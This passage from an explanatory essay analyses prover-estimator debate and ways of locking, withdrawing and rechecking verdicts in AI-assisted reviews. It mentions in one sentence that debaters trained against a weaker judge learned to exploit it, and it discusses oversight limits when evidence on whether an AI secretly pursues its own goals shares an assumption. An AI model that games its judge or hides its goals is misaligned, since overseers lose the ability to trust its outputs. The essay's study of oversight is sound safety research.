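*Completeness* means that an honest prover can earn a reward. If the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and the splits are ρ-stable, then its average payoff against any estimator is at least

1/ρ^(*d* + 1).

For example, suppose a claim is true and ρ = 4, but the estimator gives the claim only 80 percent. To keep its later probabilities consistent with this, it must be wrong by at least 5 points on some subclaim, because four times its largest error must cover the 20 points. The prover picks that subclaim for the next round, which counts four times as much, so a 5-point error there reduces the estimator's reward as much as a 20-point error would have in the round before. The estimator can put off the loss from round to round, but only until the last round, when the human judges the claim. The starting reward it gains by lying is only a quarter of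 that loss, so it would have done better to be honest.

*Soundness* limits what a dishonest prover can earn. For any prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average payoff below

P(correct)/ρ^(*d* + 1) + η,

where P(correct) is the share of questions the prover answers correctly and η is a small tolerance. A prover that is right half the time therefore gets little more than half of what an honest prover is sure of. This holds even if the prover's arguments are unstable and full of subclaims that nobody can answer.

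The guaranteed payoff shrinks quickly with depth:

| ρ | One split | Three splits | Five splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/64 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 1/256 | 1/4,096 |
| 10 | 1/100 | 1/10,000 | 1/1,000,000 |

Because a small payoff is hard to learn from, training needs on the order of ρ^*d* debates to get a useful signal, according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues. That is still far fewer than the *q*^*d* or so needed by ordinary recursive debate with a critic that picks subclaims at random. With 12 subclaims per split (*q* = 12), three splits (*d* = 3) and ρ = 4, training needs about 64 debates instead of 1,728.

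The estimator may need a great deal of computation, however. The proof bounds it by a constant times

*q* × 2^(3*q*) × *n* × *d*²/η²,

where *n* is the length of the question and each step may consult the prover's model. The exponential factor arises because the estimator has to consider every combination of true and false subclaims. It is about 33,000 for five subclaims, a billion for ten and 69 billion for 12. The tolerance η also has to be smaller than the guaranteed payoff, or the soundness limit means little. With ρ = 4 and three splits, 1/η² is therefore more than 65,000. These are upper limits, and a trained estimator might need much less, but they count against splitting a claim into many parts at once.

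The guarantee also concerns the average payoff over many questions, so it describes what training rewards and doesn't certify any single answer. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but it does so using a procedure that needs the true answers, so a usable estimator would still have to be found through training.

Finally, the two systems must know roughly the same things. In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a plainer account of the first version, Irving says that the argument no longer holds if the prover is a much stronger model than the estimator. When another commenter asks about a systematically biased human judge, Irving agrees that this is a serious problem, because the bias can make the whole argument tree unsafe before the debate begins.

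### Correct arguments that the protocol rejects

Suppose a proof has 100 steps, all correct and necessary. A dishonest estimator can claim that exactly one step is wrong, with each equally likely to be the wrong one. It then gives each step a 99 percent chance of being correct, which is only 1 point too low, but gives the theorem 0 percent. The honest estimator gave the same kind of answer about the ten ranges.

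The prover can exploit an error of only 1 point on any step, so it earns very little for being right. With ρ = 100 and a single split, its guaranteed payoff is 1/10,000. Arranging the steps in ten groups of ten doesn't remove the problem, because errors can still grow tenfold at each of the two levels. If a correct argument has no stable decomposition, the protocol in effect rejects it. Because this error is a false rejection, Brown-Cohen and Irving describe stability as a condition for usefulness, not safety.

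Beth Barnes argues in the same discussion that this leaves the original problem unsolved. She and Christiano had asked how to tell long, honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and it was already clear that ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated was safe. She would prefer a protocol that could recognise when the debaters could find a flaw if one existed. For example, a debater who understands the theory behind a primality test can quickly tell whether a proposed lemma is right, even though the proof needs every lemma.

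Barnes's objection seems right about proofs, but many practical claims don't depend on every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean to check the mathematical subclaims and debate for those that rest on noisy evidence. The hospital could also make its argument more stable by adding other evidence about waiting times, such as clinic logs and a patient survey, so that one bad script couldn't decide the result. How often such evidence exists is an empirical question, and it helps only if the sources don't share a fault.

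### When the evidence shares an assumption

Bowkis and colleagues consider a safety assessment based on ten research papers, each giving evidence that a new AI system is not secretly pursuing its own goals. If the papers are independent, the combined evidence is very strong. But they might all assume the same theory of how AI systems behave, and if that theory is wrong, all ten could be misleading.

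Suppose each of ten papers would miss a dangerous system 20 percent of the time. If the papers were independent, all ten would miss it about one time in ten million. But if they share an assumption that has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, and all ten would miss the danger if it were, the chance that they all miss it is at least 5 percent. Someone who multiplied the ten probabilities would then be far too confident, even if each one was accurate.

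A forum note, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, applies the same point to the first version of prover-estimator debate, which included a method for making an argument stable by majority vote over independent pieces of evidence. If a shared blind spot makes all the pieces fail together, adding more of them doesn't lower the risk. Checking them one at a time doesn't reveal the problem, because each fails no more often than it would if they were independent. Even with a correlation of 0.01, any number of votes counts for no more than 100 independent ones.

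The revised paper drops the voting method, and its definition of stability allows for errors that coincide. The estimator's conditional probabilities can also show that two subclaims would fail together, but only if the connection between them has been identified. Bowkis and colleagues expect many connections to remain unknown. Some may appear only when three or more papers are considered together.

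The rule for combining the subclaims can also be wrong. Suppose the rule is to call a system safe if most of the ten papers are correct, but each paper claims only that the system is safe if the shared theory holds. Then all ten papers could be correct and the system could still be dangerous if the theory is false. More accurate probabilities for the papers wouldn't reveal this error, because it lies in the step from the papers to the conclusion. To fix it, the shared theory would have to be a separate subclaim that the conclusion depends on.

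Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing oversight protocols can't yet combine correlated judgements well enough for such assessments. Prover-estimator debate lets the estimator state correlations, but it doesn't show how to discover them.

### The only test so far

Other forms of debate have produced mixed results. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), one AI model proposed a solution and an independent critic challenged it before a weaker judge. The debate raised the judge's F1 score by 7 to 16 points over simpler forms of AI judging in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) notes that training with a weaker judge has improved accuracy on mathematical problems but has also led the debaters to exploit the judge. Neither paper tested prover-estimator debate.

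As of December 2026, the only published test of that protocol appears to be in *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), which used the first version. The debates were about multiple-choice questions on long passages of text. Small Llama models, mostly with one billion parameters, played both the prover and the estimator. Stronger AI models replaced the human judge.

Neither the estimator nor the prover learned reliably. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent, with no clear upward trend. The prover's average reward remained mostly negative, and it behaved much like the untrained model. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims were mostly unrelated to the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50 percent even though it could read the passage.

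Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what training teaches, and say that larger models alone wouldn't solve it. Their experiment can't establish that, because a prover that can't split a claim sensibly and an estimator that can't judge the parts would fail under almost any rules. The researchers list the small models as a limitation. They also changed the rewards, so the estimator learned to match the stronger models' labels instead of gaining what the prover lost.

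The debates were also shallow, and Guan and Hou did not plant hidden flaws or measure obfuscation. Their result is therefore evidence that the protocol is hard to train, but it provides little evidence about whether the protocol can handle obfuscated arguments. They recommend training the estimator alone until its probabilities are reliable, then training the two systems together, and only then testing them on deep arguments with hidden flaws.

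## Which verdicts to lock and how to reopen the others

Until reviewers can reliably pass on probabilities, most reviews will use yes-or-no verdicts, and a designer has to choose which to lock. Locking a verdict does little harm if that kind of verdict is almost never wrong. The strongest example is the verdict that a lemma's proof is correct when a computer has checked it.

### Lemmas that a proof checker accepts

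Lean checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules, and rerunning it gives the same answer. In the chain model, the fresh error rate *e* of such a verdict is close to zero, so later verdicts inherit almost no errors from it.

The LEAP system of Kung and colleagues solves more problems when it keeps these verdicts. It can store several plans for proving a theorem, each with its own list of lemmas. If one plan fails, LEAP tries another but keeps every lemma it has proved. When the researchers stopped the plans from sharing lemmas, LEAP solved 22 of 30 easier competition problems instead of 25, and 12 of 30 harder ones instead of 17.

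Lean can confirm that a plan's lemmas imply the theorem, but not that they are any easier to prove. An AI reviewer therefore judges whether each plan makes progress, and LEAP looks for a different plan if the reviewer rejects it. Kung and colleagues removed this reviewer for one hard problem from the 2025 Putnam, a North American mathematics competition for undergraduates. LEAP then failed eight times, whereas it had needed only two attempts with the reviewer. In one failure, it expanded the definitions in a statement and contracted them again, which produced a lemma identical to the original statement. The plan still passed Lean's check because the lemma did imply the statement. A single problem is thin evidence for the reviewer's value, but the failure shows that a locked verdict settles only the exact question the checker answered.

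People still have to check that the formal statement matches what its author meant. Lean experts wrote and checked all 60 competition statements by hand. Yao, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification*, used AI to prove that programs meet their specifications. They took the theorem statements as given, and where an AI model had written the program, they compared the program with the specification by hand before any proving began. For the hospital report, Lean could prove that the script deletes exactly the rows with no appointment date, but the proof would not show whether those patients were still waiting.

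Errors can also enter when a system misreads a published result. Liu and colleagues report that in one run, Danus read "dimension ≥ 3" in a published theorem as "dimension > 3". This made the theorem look weaker than it was, so Danus got stuck on one case until a human expert found the mistake. A misreading that made the theorem look stronger could have led to a false proof.

### Withdrawing a verdict

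Most verdicts on a hospital report would come from people or AI models, so the designer needs a way to withdraw them. The standard method comes from the truth maintenance system that Jon Doyle described in 1979. As *PACMI* (2026) explains, such a system records the justification for each conclusion and relabels the conclusions that depend on a justification when it fails. For a review, this means four steps:

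1. Record which parts and earlier verdicts each new verdict rests on, including their exact versions.
2. When a verdict fails, follow the dependency graph to everything that rests on it.
3. Suspend those verdicts, which makes them unsettled but doesn't reject them.
4. Recheck them in dependency order and leave all other verdicts alone.

Suppose the reviewer of C-D notices that the hospital's chart covers only 9,000 patients, and the rules let her object. Someone traces the number back through B to A, rereads the cleaning script and rejects it. The verdicts on B, C, D and E are now unsettled. The agent restores the missing rows, and the reviewers go through the parts in order. B passes again with new averages, C needs a new chart, D turns out to be false, and E loses its only support. If the correction had changed nothing that C takes from B, the old verdicts on C, D and E could have been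 restored without another check.

Withdrawal saves little work here because everything depends on A, but it saves more when the graph branches. If the report also compared running costs using the hospital's accounts, the verdict on that comparison would stand. And if lower costs were enough to justify extending the system, E would still have a valid reason and could stay accepted. Johan de Kleer's 1986 variant labels each conclusion with the sets of assumptions under which it holds, so reviewers could see what follows under each reading of a blank appointment date.

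Yao and colleagues use a status between locked and open. A lemma is "provisional" until everything it rests on is "stable". Other work can build on a provisional lemma, but the system tracks that work and can undo it. If the lemma turns out to be false, the system returns to the nearest point that doesn't depend on it. A hospital reviewer could similarly treat B as provisional and carry on with C, knowing that B may change.

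### How much work selective withdrawal saves

The best measurements are in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026), in which Wang, Wu and colleagues tested an AI agent that had to decide whether to publish items such as software libraries. In one simulated history, a library uses a model, and the model carries a signature made with a security key. The agent checks all three and stores the passing verdicts. Many conversations later, a user mentions that the key is no longer valid, but doesn't name the library. The library would now fail a check, although its stored verdict was correct when the agent recorded it.

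The researchers compared several ways of handling the stored verdicts. Of the items that should have failed because of a fault upstream, the middle column gives the share that were published.

| Treatment of stored verdicts | Wrongly published | Checks per item |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them and check everything | 0% | 1.00 |
| Keep them unless the item itself fails | 61.9% | 0.27 |
| Suspend all earlier verdicts after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
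| Suspend only the recorded dependents | 0.3% | 0.63 |

Telling the agent about the upstream failure in its prompt didn't work well. When the agent relied on an outdated verdict without checking it, it published 645 of 657 items if the prompt didn't mention the failure and 199 of 318 if it did. Suspending the verdict worked better because the agent no longer had to work out the chain of dependencies itself.

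The method depends heavily on complete records. In another test, users sometimes stated a dependency in a different conversation from the one where the agent gave the verdict, and the system failed to record some of these links. The agent wrongly published one of the 370 items whose chain of dependencies was complete, but 40 of the 81 with a missing link. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) proves for a similar system that withdrawing a premise removes exactly its recorded dependents, but this guarantee doesn't cover missing links. Wang and colleagues conclude that if records are incomplete and a single failure is unacceptable, the agent should check everything.

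A system that guesses at missing links might suspend too much. *TRACE* (2026) requires a second check to confirm each guess. For example, a change of destination might invalidate a travel plan, but a later conversation about trains doesn't invalidate it just because both concern travel.

Wang and colleagues tested the reuse and withdrawal of verdicts but did not test overlapping parts or varied order. Their task was also easier than a review in one respect, because in most of their cases someone announced the failure. A reviewer who misreads a cleaning script gets no such notice.

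### Committing later

A system can also reduce the need for withdrawals by waiting longer before it accepts a claim. Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPREWIND*, combined the two approaches in an AI agent that searches the web and writes research reports. The system keeps a graph of sources, claims, competing explanations and draft text. Before the agent commits to a claim, a language model estimates three numbers between 0 and 1:

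- how far the commitment would narrow the competing explanations
- how much contrary evidence it would push aside
- how much work it would take to undo

The system calculates the risk by averaging these numbers and multiplying by the chance that later research would *not* expose a mistake. It blocks the commitment if the risk is above 0.35. For example, if the average is 0.8 and later research has an even chance of exposing a mistake, the risk is 0.40 and the agent has to wait. If the agent plans a further check that raises the chance of discovery to 80 percent, the risk falls to 0.16 and it can go ahead. The rule allows early commitments when someone is likely to test them later, which a lock would prevent.

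If strong contrary evidence arrives after the system commits to a claim, the system withdraws the claim and marks the plans and text that depend on it as out of date. It keeps findings that have independent support.

The system raised the share of reference findings that the reports contained by an average of 3.6 percentage points across four models and two sets of 100 research tasks. Separate tests of the system's parts used GPT-4o as the agent. The table gives their results for one set of tasks, except in the last column, which covers the whole experiment.

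| Version | Reference findings recovered | Commitments that later evidence contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 16.2% | 31.7% |
| Withdrawal only | 17.8% | 31.2% |
| Blocking only | 19.0% | 14.5% |
| Both | 19.6% | 13.1% |

The last column understates the benefit of withdrawal, because it counts a bad commitment even if the system later repaired it. But blocking also recovered more findings than withdrawal. Adding withdrawal to blocking gained only 0.6 points, which is close to the normal variation between runs. This suggests that preventing a bad commitment helps more than repairing it, probably because the agent has already used some of its limited searches by the time contrary evidence arrives.

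The experiment concerns an agent's own claims, not verdicts passed between reviewers. It also shows the same weakness as Wang's system, since some outdated text survived when the graph lacked a dependency.

### Conflicts that can stay locked

Withdrawal starts from a verdict that has failed, but reviewers often know only that several verdicts conflict. *CORE* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes conflicts that a reliable checker has certified from those that a language model has only flagged as possible.

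They give an example from a puzzle in which a player has to make 24 from the numbers 1, 3, 4 and 6. Suppose a model starts with 1 + 3 = 4. A program can try every way of combining the remaining 4, 4 and 6 and confirm that none gives 24. The search can then return directly to the first step, whatever the model tried afterwards, and never needs to try that step again. (A correct solution is 6 ÷ (1 − 3/4).)

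A certified conflict is a set of choices that no valid solution contains, so a search can permanently rule out that combination. If a language model only suspects that some choices conflict, permanently banning the combination could remove the right answer. Song and colleagues recommend using such suspicions to guide the search, but letting them expire or requiring confirmation.

On puzzles about colouring networks of 30 points, an exact checker with certified conflicts needed a median of 134.5 checks, compared with 223.5 for going back one step at a time. On five sets of reasoning and programming tasks, a small language model solved 75.9 percent of problems with certified conflicts and 74.9 percent with the softer kind. The softer, more cautious kind needed about a third more checks per problem (14.3 instead of 10.9). Song and colleagues didn't test permanent bans based on a model's suspicions,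 so the case against them rests on logic.

In the hospital review, the reports *x* = *y*, *y* = *z* and *x* ≠ *z* form a certified conflict. The reviewers can lock the fact that at least one report is false while leaving all three verdicts open. CORE first changes the latest choice in a conflict, much as the locked review always rejected the last report. This does less harm in a search, because a search can change earlier choices if every alternative to the latest one fails, whereas a reviewer who rejects the last report may never return to the others.

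### Finding and repairing a small conflict

A long list of verdicts may contain a contradiction without anyone knowing where it is. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) presents QXR, a method that searches such a list for a minimal conflict, in the sense used earlier for majority votes.

Suppose a set of 32 claims contains a contradiction. An AI judge checks the first 16 claims and, if they don't conflict, checks the other 16. If either half conflicts by itself, the search continues within that half. If neither does, the contradiction must involve claims from both. The judge then keeps one half in view while narrowing down the other, and afterwards narrows down the first. With a perfect judge, the number of judgements is roughly proportional to the size of the conflict times the logarithm of the number of claims. Comparing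 every pair among 30 claims would take 435 judgements and would still miss the contradiction among the three reports about patient lists.

QXR then repairs the set by removing at least one claim from every conflict it has found, while trying to remove as few as possible. Finding the smallest repair is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case, so QXR uses a quick approximation. It then rechecks the remaining claims and repeats the process if necessary.

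The researchers tested QXR on sets of about 30 claims with planted contradictions. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to choose the largest consistent set in one go, it kept 62 percent of the valid claims on one dataset. With QXR it kept 96 percent, while the share of kept claims that were valid fell from 99.7 to 97.5 percent. On an easier dataset, Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better without QXR. All the planted conflicts in the first dataset were between two claims, so its results provide little evidence about contradictions that appear only among three or more.

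The smallest repair may also remove the correct claim. Suppose the hospital's register correctly lists 10,000 patients, but the analysis, the figure and an appendix each give 9,000. Removing the register's count resolves every conflict with a single deletion but leaves three wrong numbers. He and colleagues warn that consistent claims can still be false. They suggest a larger penalty for removing reliable claims, though they have not tested this. For a review, it would be safer to treat a minimal conflict as a list of verdicts to reopen. If every part repeats the same wrong number, there is no conflict to find, and the same is true of other errors that overlapping checks share.

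### Using local verdicts as search hints

A designer can avoid some of these repairs by using local verdicts to direct attention without making them final. In the fact-checking system mentioned earlier, from *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the global judge uses local verdicts only as hints. The local judge sees 25 sentences at a time, with an overlap of ten. If it finds neither support nor a contradiction, the global judge searches the whole text without a hint.

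In one example, an answer states that verified new users can extend a free trial by seven days. One sentence in the source applies the offer to free trials, another limits it to verified new users, and a third gives the length of the extension. Each local check covers only two sentences, so local review wrongly rejects the claim as unsupported. Locking that verdict would have preserved the error, but the global judge combines all three sentences and accepts the claim.

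| Dataset and method | Faulty answers caught | Flagged answers that were faulty | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 408 answers, local only | 65.5% | 85.1% | 0.740 |
| 408 answers, local and global | 71.8% | 84.5% | 0.776 |
| 2,675 answers, local only | 88.1% | 81.1% | 0.845 |
| 2,675 answers, local and global | 92.0% | 78.1% | 0.845 |

The global judge caught more faulty answers on both datasets, but on the larger one it also raised enough extra false alarms to leave the overall score unchanged. The comparison doesn't show whether the hints helped, because no version used the same global judge without them. Splitting the review also saves less reading under this design, since someone still has to read everything, so it wouldn't suit a codebase that no reviewer can read whole.

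### When a recheck is worth its cost

Rechecking every verdict would amount to a second full review. A simple rule is to recheck a verdict when

*p* × *D* > *c*,

where *p* is the probability that the verdict is wrong, *D* is the damage if it is, and *c* is the cost of the check. Suppose a verdict has a 3 percent chance of being wrong and 40 other parts depend on it. If redoing each part costs as much as one check, the expected damage is 0.03 × 40 = 1.2 checks, so a recheck is worthwhile. With 30 dependents it would be 0.9, and the verdict could stand.

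This assumes that an error spoils every dependent and that a recheck always finds it. If only half of the dependents would be affected, the expected damage falls to 0.6. A recheck can also do harm. Suppose the second judge catches 90 percent of errors but wrongly overturns 5 percent of correct verdicts, at a cost of four checks each time. The expected benefit is then

0.03 × 0.9 × 40 − 0.97 × 0.05 × 4 = 0.89,

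which is less than the cost of the check. *D* should also include harm outside the review. For the hospital, extending a useless booking system to every clinic would cost far more than redoing five parts of a report.

An objection can change whether a verdict should be reopened. A has four dependents, so if it has a 3 percent chance of being wrong and each item again counts as one check, the expected damage is only 0.12 checks. Now suppose a reviewer notices the missing patients, and such a mismatch appears in 40 percent of reviews where the script is wrong and 2 percent where it is right. The chance that A is wrong rises to 38 percent and the expected damage to 1.5 checks, so A should be reopened.

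Yao and colleagues apply similar reasoning to theorem proving. Their system weighs the cost of each attempt against its likely effect on the whole task, including whether a lemma would help with several other proofs. It solved at least as many problems as every competing system and cost up to 31 percent less than the strongest one. This supports concentrating effort where it matters most, although the comparison tested the whole system rather than decisions about rechecking alone.

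### Three objections to reopening

A review with no final verdicts might never end. Two judges who disagree could keep reversing each other, and a verdict may be reopened even after it passes a recheck. Wang's system suspends every verdict that rests on an older version of an item. If a suspended verdict passes a recheck, the newer version is still on record, so the system suspends the verdict again the next time the agent needs it. A review could prevent this by recording which evidence each recheck considered and reopening the verdict only for new evidence. CORE avoids endless loops similarly, by never trying the same choice twice from the same position.

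The objection that rechecking takes too much work is stronger when dependencies are dense, since one failure may suspend nearly every verdict. But many verdicts turn out not to affect the conclusion. In one Danus run, the system verified 687 facts, and the final theorem rested on only about ten. A designer who waits until the conclusion is known can recheck only the verdicts that support it. The drawback is that other people may waste more work building on an early error before it is found, so waiting suits parts that are quick to redo better than a week-long computation.

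The most serious objection to reopening verdicts is that a less accurate judge may overturn a correct one. If the first reviewer is right 97 percent of the time and the second only 90 percent, always replacing the first verdict with the second raises the error rate from 3 to 10 percent. Reopening is easier to justify when someone has found a specific problem with the verdict. Once the missing patients have reduced the chance that A is right to 62 percent, a judge who is right 90 percent of the time should usually improve the verdict, though she may be less accurate on disputed cases, which are probably harder than average.

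The second judge should see the objection but not the old verdict, because seeing that verdict can keep her from correcting it. Better still, she should have evidence the first reviewer lacked. In the hospital case, she could restore the deleted rows and rerun the analysis, which would test the script directly instead of adding another opinion about it.
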